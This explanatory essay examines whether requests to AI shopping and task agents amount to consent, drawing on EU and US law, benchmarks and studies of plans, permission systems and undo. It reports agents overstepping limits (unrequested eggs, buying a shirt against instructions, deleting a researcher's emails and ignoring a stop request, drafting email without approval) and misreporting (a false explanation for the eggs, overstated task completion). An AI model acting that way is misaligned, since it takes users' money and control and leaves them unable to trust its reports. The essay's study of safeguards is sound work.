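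Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone was happy for the agent to call the airport, even though nobody had asked it to. It is unclear why the people who wrote rules were more permissive. They may have felt that an action reaching them under their own rule had already passed a check. Or the groups may have differed from the start, since Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended.

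The result isn't strong evidence against having users specify things themselves, because "ask" let them put off the decision. A booking form doesn't let a traveller put off choosing the date. In the rule-writing group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. These participants still reported a high level of control over the agent, with no reliable difference from the other groups.

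## Does a conversational request amount to consent?

Most of the people in Yan's experiment at least saw an action before it went ahead, but someone who types "Get more coffee for the office" to a shopping agent may be agreeing to a purchase that nobody has chosen yet.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's law on personal data, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Contract law sets a lower standard. Courts mostly go by what a person said and did, so a buyer can owe money for something they never thought about. A request may therefore commit the user to pay without meeting the regulation's standard for consent.

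### A coffee order

Suppose four shops sell suitable coffee in three bag sizes, and the agent can order from one to five bags. The request fits 60 orders. The agent picks five one-kilo bags from one shop and pays £110.

The user could not have known the seller, the price or the quantity when making the request, because the agent had not chosen them yet. The agent could fix this by showing the user the order before paying.

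The request also lacks a specific object, since it covers all 60 orders equally. People can consent to a range of outcomes, as Maes did when she let her mechanic decide how to repair the car. If the user had asked for one bag from the usual shop, only three orders would remain, and most people would accept any of them as what they had agreed to. Without such limits, the user has agreed to let the agent buy coffee, but we can hardly say they agreed to five kilos of it.

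A conversational request meets the standard of free choice better than many forms do. The user started the exchange and didn't have to accept a licence agreement to use software they had already paid for. But an agent that presents a single product hides the alternatives, and the company behind it may earn more from some sellers than from others.

A user can try to withdraw consent by saying "cancel that", which takes no more effort than the original request. This works only if the agent hasn't ordered yet or the shop is willing to cancel.

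An ordinary shopping form would meet the first two conditions much better. The buyer chooses a shop, sees the price and sets the quantity, or at least accepts a visible default.

### A European rule about a button

Lawmakers have written some of these protections into rules for online shops. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2022) requires a trader to show certain facts clearly and prominently just before the consumer places an order, including the product's main characteristics and the total price with taxes. The consumer must then explicitly acknowledge that the order means paying. If the site uses a button, its label must be "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. A consumer who orders from a site that breaks this rule isn't bound by the contract.

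Another article requires traders to get the buyer's express consent to any extra payment, such as for insurance added to a booking. A buyer who paid because they didn't reject a default option can get the money back. Forms can lead people to accept defaults they didn't want, and the article doesn't count that as consent. An agent that adds insurance without telling the buyer creates a similar problem, but the article applies to traders, and the trader may see only that the buyer's software ticked the box.

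The directive also lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they usually pay to send the goods back. This would help the user with five kilos of coffee, but not someone who bought goods that spoil quickly or booked a hotel room for a particular date. Passenger transport is outside most of the directive, although the rules on buttons and extras still apply, so someone who buys a train ticket in the EU gets a warning before paying but has no right under the directive to withdraw afterwards.

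### An American rule about mistakes

In the United States, the main state law on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

One section covers people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", which includes an ordinary automated checkout. They can undo the result if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, they must notify the other party promptly once they discover the mistake, return the goods or follow reasonable instructions about them, and not have benefited from them. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* enacts this rule. The uniform text doesn't let sellers remove the protection by contract.

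The drafters give the example of a buyer who types 1,000 widgets instead of 100 and sends the order before noticing. They suggest that sellers guard against this with a screen that shows the order and asks the buyer to confirm it. Once a seller provides one, the special protection no longer applies, and the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake. The test is whether the buyer had a chance to correct the error, so even a buyer who has stopped paying attention to confirmation screens loses the protection.

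### When the buyer's agent presses the button

Both rules assume that a person is looking at the seller's screen. The EU directive requires the trader to ensure that "the consumer" acknowledges the obligation to pay, and it doesn't mention software that shops for consumers.

One could argue that the agent acts for the consumer, so its click counts as the consumer's. The shop would then have done its duty, even though the consumer never saw the label meant to warn them. One could also argue that only a human being can explicitly acknowledge anything. The consumer would then not be bound, and shops, which may be unable to tell an agent from a person, would risk supplying goods to buyers who can refuse to pay. The first reading seems more workable, but it removes most of the rule's practical value.

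An agent could preserve that value by telling the user the product, the total price and the obligation to pay, then waiting for an answer. It could also let the user press the button. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well shops' websites serve agents, notes that one large assistant scaled back its built-in checkout in March 2026 and sent buyers to the merchant's checkout.

An agent can pass on only what the shop discloses, though. In the benchmark's pilot, an agent had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The rate page gave a nightly price that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so even after reading the whole page, the agent couldn't tell whether the stay was within budget. A person filling in the resort's form would have had the same difficulty at that point. Under the EU directive, a consumer doesn't have to pay additional charges that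 the trader failed to disclose.

American law is clearer about whether a contract exists. Under the 1999 Act, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. In their comments, the drafters treat an electronic agent as its user's tool. If a company programs its computer to reorder stock, for example, the orders count as the company's own.

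The rule on mistakes is less helpful to people with their own agents. Suppose someone types "100 bags" instead of "10" into a shop's chatbot, which places the order immediately. The rule should apply because the person made the error, the chatbot belongs to the shop, and there was no chance to correct it. Now suppose the person types "10 bags" to their own agent, and the agent orders 100. The agent made the error and doesn't belong to the shop, so the rule doesn't protect the person, even though the two chat windows might look identical.

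The drafters considered a buyer whose own system changes an order from 100 to 1,000. If the buyer and seller had agreed on a procedure for detecting such changes, and only the buyer followed it, the buyer can escape the order if the seller would have caught the change by following it too. Otherwise the outcome depends on the contract and the general law of mistake. It may also be hard to say whose agent an AI system is when an AI company runs it, a shop pays commission on its sales, and a customer gives it instructions.

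Regulators have begun to address agents directly. According to the law firm TLT's *Agentic AI*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and three other regulators asked for views on agentic AI at the end of 2025. In March 2026, the CMA told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. The CMA's starting point, as the law firm Linklaters summarises it in *Custobots and consumer law*, is that consumer law applies whether a human makes a decision or delegates it to a bot.

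An accompanying policy paper discusses an agent that compares prices, switches providers and buys things for a consumer. According to the law firm Ashurst, the risks the paper identifies include mistaken switches and hidden incentives. The recommended safeguards include mandatory confirmation, clear disclosure, and businesses accepting liability for what the agent does. This would put much of the risk on the company supplying the agent, which can reduce errors more easily than the customer can. But a recommended safeguard doesn't give the customer a right to a refund, or settle whether an agent's click counts as its user's acknowledgement.

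### Saying yes aloud

A spoken "yes" raises some of the same problems even when the person is present and listening. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) examines a feature of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Other companies can build add-ons for Alexa, called skills, which sometimes need personal data such as an email address. Users previously had to grant access in a phone app. The new feature let a skill ask for permission during a conversation and let the user agree aloud.

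Seymour and colleagues accept that asking on the spot is more convenient, but argue that it can undermine informed consent. The user is in the middle of something else and has only seconds to answer. Because everything comes from one speaker, the user may also be unsure whether they are dealing with Amazon or the other company. On a screen, a logo or a separate window can help show which company it is.

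In a second study, *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), they asked experts from universities, industry and the public sector what spoken consent should require. The experts rated possible requirements drawn from regulations, research ethics and earlier studies, and discussed their reasons over several rounds. The resulting recommendations include asking users to make fewer decisions and treating permissions differently depending on whether the user can opt out. The study reports expert judgement, so it can't show whether users would understand more if designers followed the advice. It also concerns data sharing rather than purchases, although time pressure and missing detail would be problems for both.

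The EU directive makes some allowance for media with little space or time for information, but the trader must still provide the essentials through the medium before the sale, including the product, the seller, the total price and the right to withdraw. An assistant ordering the coffee could say, "Five one-kilo bags from Hill Coffee, £110 including delivery. You can return them within fourteen days. Shall I order?" That takes about eight seconds to say and covers everything the original request left open. For telephone sales, EU countries may also provide that consumers aren't bound until they have signed the offer or agreed in writing.

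### Terms that nobody reads

A vague request can be compared fairly only with the behaviour of real buyers, who seldom read everything before clicking. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read more than a small part.

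In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested whether people would notice absurd terms of service. They asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop, whose terms let it share data with employers and the US National Security Agency and required users to give up their first-born child as payment.

About 74% of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that would take around half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses about data sharing and giving up a child. The students had little reason to be careful, since joining was free and people reasonably doubt that anyone would enforce the clause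 about the child. But Bakos and colleagues observed much the same behavior in real shoppers.

A click on "I agree" is therefore poor evidence of informed consent to the fine print. Even the drafters of the 1999 Act doubted that a clause on page 3 of a standard contract would show genuine agreement to receive notices electronically. Buyers who click do usually know the item, quantity and price, but the user who made the coffee request didn't know even those.

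An agent also has an advantage because it can read the terms. NameDrop's terms of service would take about 29 minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, but a language model could search them in seconds and warn the user about the clause on giving up a first-born child. The user would then be better informed than nearly anyone who fills in a form, as long as the agent recognises which clauses the user would care about.

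### Visa's test of shopping agents

If agents nearly always chose what their users wanted, gaps in consent would rarely matter. In November, Visa (2026), which is developing payment services for agents, published a test of how often 22 AI models did so on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. Each model attempted every task three times, for 990 runs.

In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) reports on an AI agent that shopped for a customer played by another AI agent. When asking for a television, the customer first mentioned that a relative had recommended a brand and that they belonged to a membership scheme, but left out their budget and several other needs. The shopping agent had to ask about the rest, and was supposed to buy nothing if no product met the requirements.

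Agents failed 42.8% of the runs. The best models passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs on average, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Models passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time, so one successful purchase was weak evidence that the next would succeed.

The most worrying figure for consent is that 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, still ended in a decision to buy. In the other failures, the agent didn't buy anything, which may be annoying but doesn't cost the customer any money.

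To rule out lucky guesses, Visa also failed agents that hadn't uncovered every requirement, even if they chose a suitable product, so the 23% isn't the share of runs that produced the wrong product. No money changed hands, because the benchmark doesn't yet cover checkout and payment. Visa invites people to try the tasks but published no human pass rate with the results, so the benchmark doesn't show that agents shop worse than people do. Someone using a website's filters could also forget to check whether a television works with a child's games console.

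Visa attributes the bad purchases to two causes: agents broke requirements they had identified, or they never uncovered them all. It didn't publish how many failures had each cause, so the share that were misread instructions is unknown. Other tests give a rough idea. *Shopping Companion* (2026) classified 69 failed shopping tasks:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claimed product features it hadn't checked | 39.1% |
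| Combined items from different shops, which made a voucher invalid | 15.9% |
| Recommended several products when the task required one | 13.0% |
| Wrong product details or source | 11.6% |
| Invented a preference | 10.1% |
| Didn't search enough | 10.1% |

Only the errors in the third row are plainly failures to follow an instruction. Adding invented preferences brings the total to 23%, and adding the voucher errors brings it to 39%. Errors about products were the largest group, such as an agent calling a device "pet-safe" because its title suggested so. A user could have written a precise request and still received the wrong thing.

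*EComAgentBench* (2026) instead compares requirements by where the agent had to find them. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, missed 12% to 20% of the requirements stated in the request, 27% to 43% of those they had to infer from information about the customer, and 29% to 40% of those they had to ask about. Stating a requirement clearly helped but didn't guarantee that the agent would respect it. *ShopSimulator* (2026) likewise found that when an agent selected a product, its most common error was to violate a limit the user had stated explicitly.

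Agents can also get quantities wrong. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), where agents had to fill a basket within a budget, requirements about quantity had the second-highest failure rate, after requirements about how items fit together.

### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received four cartons of 18 eggs that he hadn't asked for. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that Smith had given his AI agent a photograph of a shopping list. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent conceded that it had added the eggs "without any reason".

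The request was clear, since the list didn't include eggs. But according to the agent, it had only put the eggs in the cart, and Smith had checked out himself. If so, he did what counts as consent on an order form. A checkout page normally lists the items, and he presumably didn't notice the eggs among his other groceries.

The 1999 Act probably wouldn't help someone in his position, because his own agent made the mistake and a shop that displayed the cart would have given him a chance to correct it. In the EU, the exception for food that spoils quickly might also prevent him from cancelling the order if he changed his mind.

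### What a signed record proves

Companies have tried to improve the evidence of what a user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records. Only someone with the right secret key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if anyone alters the record.

In Google's original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent may then buy anything that meets those conditions. A third record shows the payment network and the bank that an agent was involved.

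A signed cart mandate is good evidence that someone with the user's key approved five bags of coffee for £110, at least as good as a shop's log of who clicked "Buy". But it doesn't prove that the user read the cart, and Smith might well have signed a mandate for 72 eggs.

An intent mandate proves less about any particular purchase, and how much it proves depends on how precise the signed limits are. If it permits "coffee for the office, up to £120", the five-kilo order falls within it, and the record supports the shop even if the user wanted one small bag. If it permits one bag for up to £30, the record shows that the agent exceeded its authority. The shopping agent may also have written the description of what the user wants and left the user to confirm it, so the record can contain an error before anyone signs.

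Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes what can happen without a shared record. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the AI company can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

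The user may have given the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier, and that permission can still be valid when today's task is only to search. The shop sees the permission but not the limit on today's task, which stays with the AI company.

Luitel argues that companies need to link the account, the agent and the task throughout the transaction. They would also need to set limits for the task, check them before each action, and keep records that reveal tampering. Before the agent starts, the user would see and approve a structured version of the request, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", which is much like a short, completed form.

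A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct a federal agency to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved. Somebody would still have to decide who pays for the shirt, since even a complete chain would show only what happened.

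### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

At the moment, the user often has to pay when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. American rules let cardholders challenge charges they didn't authorise and certain billing errors. But *Your AI can shop for you*, a report by the Utah news station KSL, relays a warning from several large banks that customers may have to pay if they authorised an agent and it misunderstood them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares this to lending someone a credit card. If the borrower buys the wrong thing, the bank still regards the payment as authorised. Kiplinger's main source runs an identity-verification company, which has an interest in presenting the risk as serious.

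Treating users like people who lend out their cards is harsh in one respect. A borrower who ignores the card owner's instructions may owe the owner the money. Software can't owe money, so the user would have to claim against the company that supplied it, and that company's terms, which the user probably hasn't read, may limit what it owes.

Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only card provider that currently covers incorrect purchases by AI. Customers of other providers may have trouble even describing their complaint. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, reports that neither major card network's current guides include a public dispute code for purchases by agents. Roberts describes liability for rogue purchases as unresolved.

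Someone who enters the wrong quantity on a form often also has to pay, unless the shop accepts a return or the law releases them from the purchase. That seems fairer, because the buyer made the error and could see the number. A user whose agent chose the quantity may have had no chance to check it.

Kiplinger suggests giving an agent its own bank account with a limited balance. With £50 in the account, the agent couldn't have bought £110 worth of coffee, whether or not the user was paying attention, but it could still have spent the £50 on eggs.

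## Can a conversational system regain the precision of a form?

An account that holds only £50 limits an agent as a form would, because the limit applies even when nobody is paying attention. Designers have tried to bring back more of a form's structure before, during and after the agent's actions, and through rules that users set once. Training agents to ask better questions also helps, but answering one question doesn't show the user what else the agent has filled in.

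The "Submit" button is one of a form's simplest protections. *Bridging UI Design and chatbot Interactions* (2025) proposes that chatbots treat submitting and resetting as explicit acts instead of inferring them from the conversation. If a traveller tells a chatbot "Actually, forget that", it may be unclear whether they mean the return journey or the whole booking. A form would have a separate control for each.

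### Plans that users can edit

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent writes out what it intends to do and waits for the user to agree. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for spreadsheets. In one example, a woman asks for a household budget. The agent asks about details such as the time period and her income. She skips a question about charts because she has no opinion. The agent doesn't ask again, but if it needs an answer, it makes an assumption and writes it into the plan.

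The plan appears beside the chat as up to seven one-sentence steps, which the user can rewrite, reorder or delete. The woman removes a category for debt payments. She then decides she does want a chart and asks for one in the chat, and the agent adds it to the plan. She runs the first four steps and checks the spreadsheet before letting the agent continue. The questions she left unanswered are now somewhat like preset values on a form, but the plan can't show every assumption because it leaves out technical details.

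In a test with 24 people, participants using plan mode stated more of their requirements in answers to the agent's questions, and fewer in later corrections, than when using the same agent without it. They also preferred plan mode, but the finished workbooks weren't notably different. People can keep correcting a spreadsheet until they like it, so they may get similar results with or without a plan. A plan should matter more for a purchase that can't be undone, such as a non-refundable ticket, but the study didn't include one. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to Excel.

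### Plans that only look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking a flight and paying off a credit card. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so people's reactions are more informative than the agent's error rate.

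In one task, the agent had to make two currency exchanges. Its plan put both in a single step, but the system could carry out only one action per step, so the agent missed an exchange. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce the right outcome, but it failed every time. People who could edit the plan could fix it by splitting the step in two, but only 10% to 13% of them got the right result.

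Editing also spoiled correct plans. In the alarm task, 89% to 95% of people got the right result when they had to accept the plan, compared with 75% to 82% when they could change it. Correcting individual actions clearly helped in only one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate in that task rose from 3–6% to 22–23%.

Across all six tasks, the four groups got the right result 47% to 56% of the time, with no significant differences among them. People who were more involved reported a heavier mental load and less confidence, but were no better at telling good plans from bad ones. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

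Even with a perfect plan, the agent got 235 of 717 tasks wrong, and in nearly half of these failures it filled in a wrong value. Software usually passes a date entered in a form straight to the booking system. But a plan step such as "Book a morning train" is ordinary language that the agent must interpret again, so a user who approves it still hasn't chosen a train.

### Pausing at the user's choices

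An agent can instead wait until it reaches a choice and then ask the user to make it. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with blind and low-vision people, who can find ordinary forms very hard to use. Screen readers convey a page in linear order, which can be slow and confusing when the page is complex. Four such users completed 40% of a set of tasks with an agent and 25% with a screen reader alone, and they were about five times faster with the agent.

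But the agent often made choices for them. During a week of normal use, it reported completing 484 tasks but completed only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the user had left out details that mattered or several options fitted the request. One user asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. In interviews, the researchers found that in 95% of such situations users never realised they had a choice.

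The researchers then built Morae, an agent that checks at each step whether the choice is unclear and whether it has enough information to explain the options. If both are true, it pauses and generates a small form. For example, when someone asks for the fastest flight between two cities, the form might have fields for the date, the class and a single or return ticket. The agent also tells the user about any preset values.

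The researchers compared Morae with Operator, an OpenAI agent, on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses that came at the right point | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Necessary pauses that the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |

About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong point, and it missed about three in ten of the necessary ones. An ordinary form always shows its required fields. Morae also did worse than Operator on tasks that didn't need a pause, so its overall success rate was only about two percentage points higher.

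In a separate test, ten blind or low-vision people used Morae, Operator and a simpler agent for shopping, calendar and document tasks. With Morae, they made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences, versus 2.98 with Operator, and completed 5.5 tasks versus 3.9. They also took longer, averaging 129 seconds versus 87. All three differences were significant. One participant was comfortable with fewer pauses and suggested letting users set how often the agent stops, which would cut the extra time for people who don't mind which option the agent picks.

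### Borrowing a form's required fields

An agent's job is easier when the website it is using has its own form. *Fara-1.5* (2026) includes an example in which a user supplies ratings for a feedback form and gives permission to submit it, but omits a required comment. The agent asks what to write, enters the user's answer word for word and submits the form without asking for permission again. The required field showed the agent exactly what was missing. This single example doesn't show how often the agent would do the same.

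Software can also check where each value came from. A form's values come from the user or from a visible default, but an agent may invent values. Before an agent acts, ProvenanceGuard, built by She and colleagues, looks for evidence that the tool suits the task, that each value comes from the request or from something the agent has found, and that the request has no other reasonable reading. If a user asked to request $30 from Daniel and the agent was about to send him $30 instead, ProvenanceGuard would block the action.

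The check misjudged fewer misaligned runs than a language model that was simply asked whether an action matched the user's intent. The share judged wrongly fell from 44.3% to 2.1% on one set of tests, but only from 32.4% to 18.7% on another, where the share of successful tasks interrupted also fell, from 31.2% to 13.0%. Users do no extra work unless the check fails. But if a traveller has never mentioned that their employer must pay, the check has no record of that limit to compare with the action.

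### Help on the ordinary screen

The user can also keep the ordinary controls and get help using them. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents DOMSteer, a browser extension that changes the page when someone asks for help. It can highlight a button, add an explanation beside it or group related items in a long list. The user then does the task on the page.

Twelve people tried DOMSteer on two complicated websites, one for exploring data and the other for experimenting with neural networks. Each person did four tasks with DOMSteer on one site and four with a chat assistant in a side panel on the other. An agent also attempted all eight tasks alone, six times each, giving 48 attempts under each condition.

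| Condition | Accuracy | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| People with DOMSteer | 100% | 48 |
| People with the chat assistant | 91.7% | 44 |
| The agent alone | 79.2% | 38 |

DOMSteer's lead over the agent was significant (p = 0.0005), but its overall lead over the chat assistant was not (p = 0.156). It was significantly more accurate than both on the data site, but no differences were significant on the neural network site. The tests treated each attempt as independent, although each person made four with each assistant, so they probably overstate the certainty somewhat.

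People were also significantly faster with DOMSteer than with the chat assistant, averaging 182 seconds per task compared with 242. The agent was faster than both.

The chat assistant's advice was often sensible but hard to apply. It usually told people looking for the most fuel-efficient car to sort a chart by miles per gallon, but they struggled to find the small, unlabelled sorting icon. Some compared only the cars visible on screen and gave the wrong answer.

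However, the researchers fixed the answers to most of the tasks in advance, so those tasks tested whether people could work the controls rather than whether they got what they wanted. The results support putting help where people need it, but they don't show that a traveller would get a more suitable ticket.

*MAESTRO* (2026) extracts the user's preferences from the conversation, stores them, and uses them to sort, filter or highlight the options on an ordinary screen. A traveller who says they dislike early starts could see the later trains first and still choose an early one.

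### Rules the software enforces

An instruction in a chat does not reliably limit what an agent does. Yan and *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) both cite a case in which an agent deleted a safety researcher's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting, and didn't stop when she told it to. A limit is more reliable if separate software checks every action against it.

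Li and colleagues built ConLeash to give a conversational system the precision of a form. When an agent wants to email a report, an ordinary prompt might offer "Allow once" or "Always allow", and "Always allow" would cover every future email to anyone. ConLeash offers narrower permissions, such as letting the agent send files from one folder to one recipient. It then allows similar emails but asks again if the agent tries to attach a file from another folder. Users can also type rules in their own words. A language model translates these rules into a formal language, and ordinary software enforces them.

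In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions. With an ordinary prompt, they chose "Always allow" in only 13.3%. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions under permissions that participants had already given, so they answered fewer prompts. These figures show that people will use narrow permissions when an interface offers them, but they don't show that people always set the right limits.

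The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions and found 291 cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had already allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of them. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, not for actions the user hasn't allowed. In one case, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Users might have accepted some of the other actions, so the figures don't show how many unwanted actions each system would have prevented.

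ConLeash takes an average of 4.69 seconds to interpret each action. Sessions averaged about 29 actions, so it would add more than two minutes to a typical session. The researchers expect that they could avoid most of this delay by preparing and storing interpretations in advance.

### Rules that still say "ask"

In Yan's experiment, most people who wrote their own rules chose "ask". For a third group, a language model reviewed each action, approved some and passed the rest to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task.

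| Measure | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After statistical adjustment, people's own rules blocked about 14.5 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the model's review, but this difference was no longer significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The 20-point gap between rules and approving each action remained significant. The rule-writers Yan recruited late can't alone explain that gap, because it was 25 points without them.

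The agent completed nearly all the necessary work in every group. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but setting them up took much of the time saved, and the total time was not reliably shorter. Over many days of use, the setup time would matter less.

Some people seem to have been reluctant to set a firm rule even when one would have been best. None of the tasks required the agent to read private information, so "never" would have blocked every unrequested action of that kind without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Keeping the decision open was reasonable because they didn't know what the agent would need later in the day. Yan suggests that software could wait until someone has approved several messages to the same person and then offer a rule for that person only.

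Firm rules also depend on software recognising which actions they cover. Yan tested a model that sorted agents' tools into categories by reading their descriptions. Under a "never" rule, it let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

### What products offered in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the products mostly let users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could neither inspect nor control.

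ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users for approval each time an action needed permission, and users couldn't approve actions in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the browser it controlled, and it freely opened Gmail. OpenAI's Codex had a clearly labelled setting for automatic review, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot still sometimes created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner also found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but reopening the old one restored it. These products change quickly, so some of these details may be out of date.

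Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the proposals: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. No proposal fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial products did. A user may want to withdraw an agent's access when a project ends, and a rule they can't change would be less useful than a form they fill in each time.

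### Why undo works for a file but not for a message

An agent can also act first and let the user reverse the result. Peng and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent report, "Page numbers added—accept or undo?" Answering takes very little effort, and people can judge page numbers in their own document better than a description of them.

Software can undo changes to a file if it keeps the old version, because restoring that version reverses everything that changed. Similarly, the DOMSteer extension can reverse its changes because it labels everything it adds to a page and can remove those additions without affecting the underlying website. Deleting a file is reversible only if a copy survives, so an agent that also deletes the backups can't undo its mistake.

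Once a message is sent, the recipient may read it, copy it or reply, and the user can't undo that by deleting their own copy. Some email programs have an "Undo send" button, which works by delaying the message for a few seconds. Yan suggests a similar countdown for agents, during which the user can cancel an action.

Payments fall between actions that are easy to undo and those that can't be undone. If an agent sends Daniel $30 by mistake, the user needs Daniel to send it back. A shop may refund a ticket but keep a fee, and the cheap fare may be gone by then. A signed payment record can help establish who approved what, but it doesn't reverse the payment.

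Actions like these can't be undone, so users need a preview to catch mistakes beforehand. An email preview can show everything the software is about to send, including the exact text, recipient and attachments. People must still read it, and they approve nearly all of Claude Code's prompts, so designers would do well to save previews for actions that users can't reverse.

Undo also depends on the user noticing the mistake. The people who didn't know that other flavours of sparkling water existed had no reason to use it. They might have learned about the other flavours from a log of the agent's actions, but the log in that study rarely showed accurately whether an action had worked, and some tasks looked complete when the agent had failed. A log is more useful if it records what changed, such as "bought lemon, £1; lime and orange were also £1", rather than the agent's own assessment of what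 it achieved.

None of these studies measured how often people use undo to recover from an agent's mistake. An undo button may also make agents less careful, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' tests of earlier agents.

### The field that nobody thought of

Each of these designs could bring back the main weakness of forms, which is that people can't express what the designer didn't foresee. Morae builds its fields from the user's request and the website on the screen. If the site has no field for sitting near a colleague, and the traveller doesn't mention wanting to, Morae probably won't create one.

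DOMSteer works within an existing page too. Before building it, the researchers recorded 159 difficulties that people had with the two websites. Fifteen arose because people wanted something the site couldn't do, such as calculate a film's return on investment. DOMSteer can sometimes add a missing tool, such as a panel for saving earlier settings, but it can't change how the website's own software works.

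ConLeash accepts rules in ordinary language but can enforce only those that can be expressed in its formal language. It enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". The formal language also can't express "allow this today only" or distinguish guests from outside the company from colleagues. A form without a field for such a limit at least shows users that they can't set it. Someone who types a rule in ordinary language may assume the software is following it, so the software needs to alert them when it can't.

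The default determines what happens to actions that nobody foresaw. In Yan's simulated day, five of the 18 actions didn't fit any of the four categories, and the agent carried them out without asking. All five were harmless and necessary, but a real agent might do something harmful that also fits no category. ConLeash prompts the user about any action that an existing permission doesn't cover. This is safer, but it means more prompts, which people may stop reading.

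An editable plan is the least restrictive of these designs because a step can contain any sentence. The traveller who would accept JFK if it saved $100 could write that. But the agent has to interpret the sentence again when it books the flight, and may misinterpret it. A field avoids this problem only for choices that someone has anticipated.

A system could have fields for the date and fare and a chat for everything else. But the two can conflict. In electronic prescribing, doctors' typed notes sometimes contradicted the values they had left in the fields. Kumar and colleagues' prototype reduces that risk by having the agent rewrite the plan when the user asks for a change in the chat. A booking agent could update its fields in the same way. If the traveller types "actually, make it Thursday", the date on the screen should change to Thursday 17 December before the agent buys anything.
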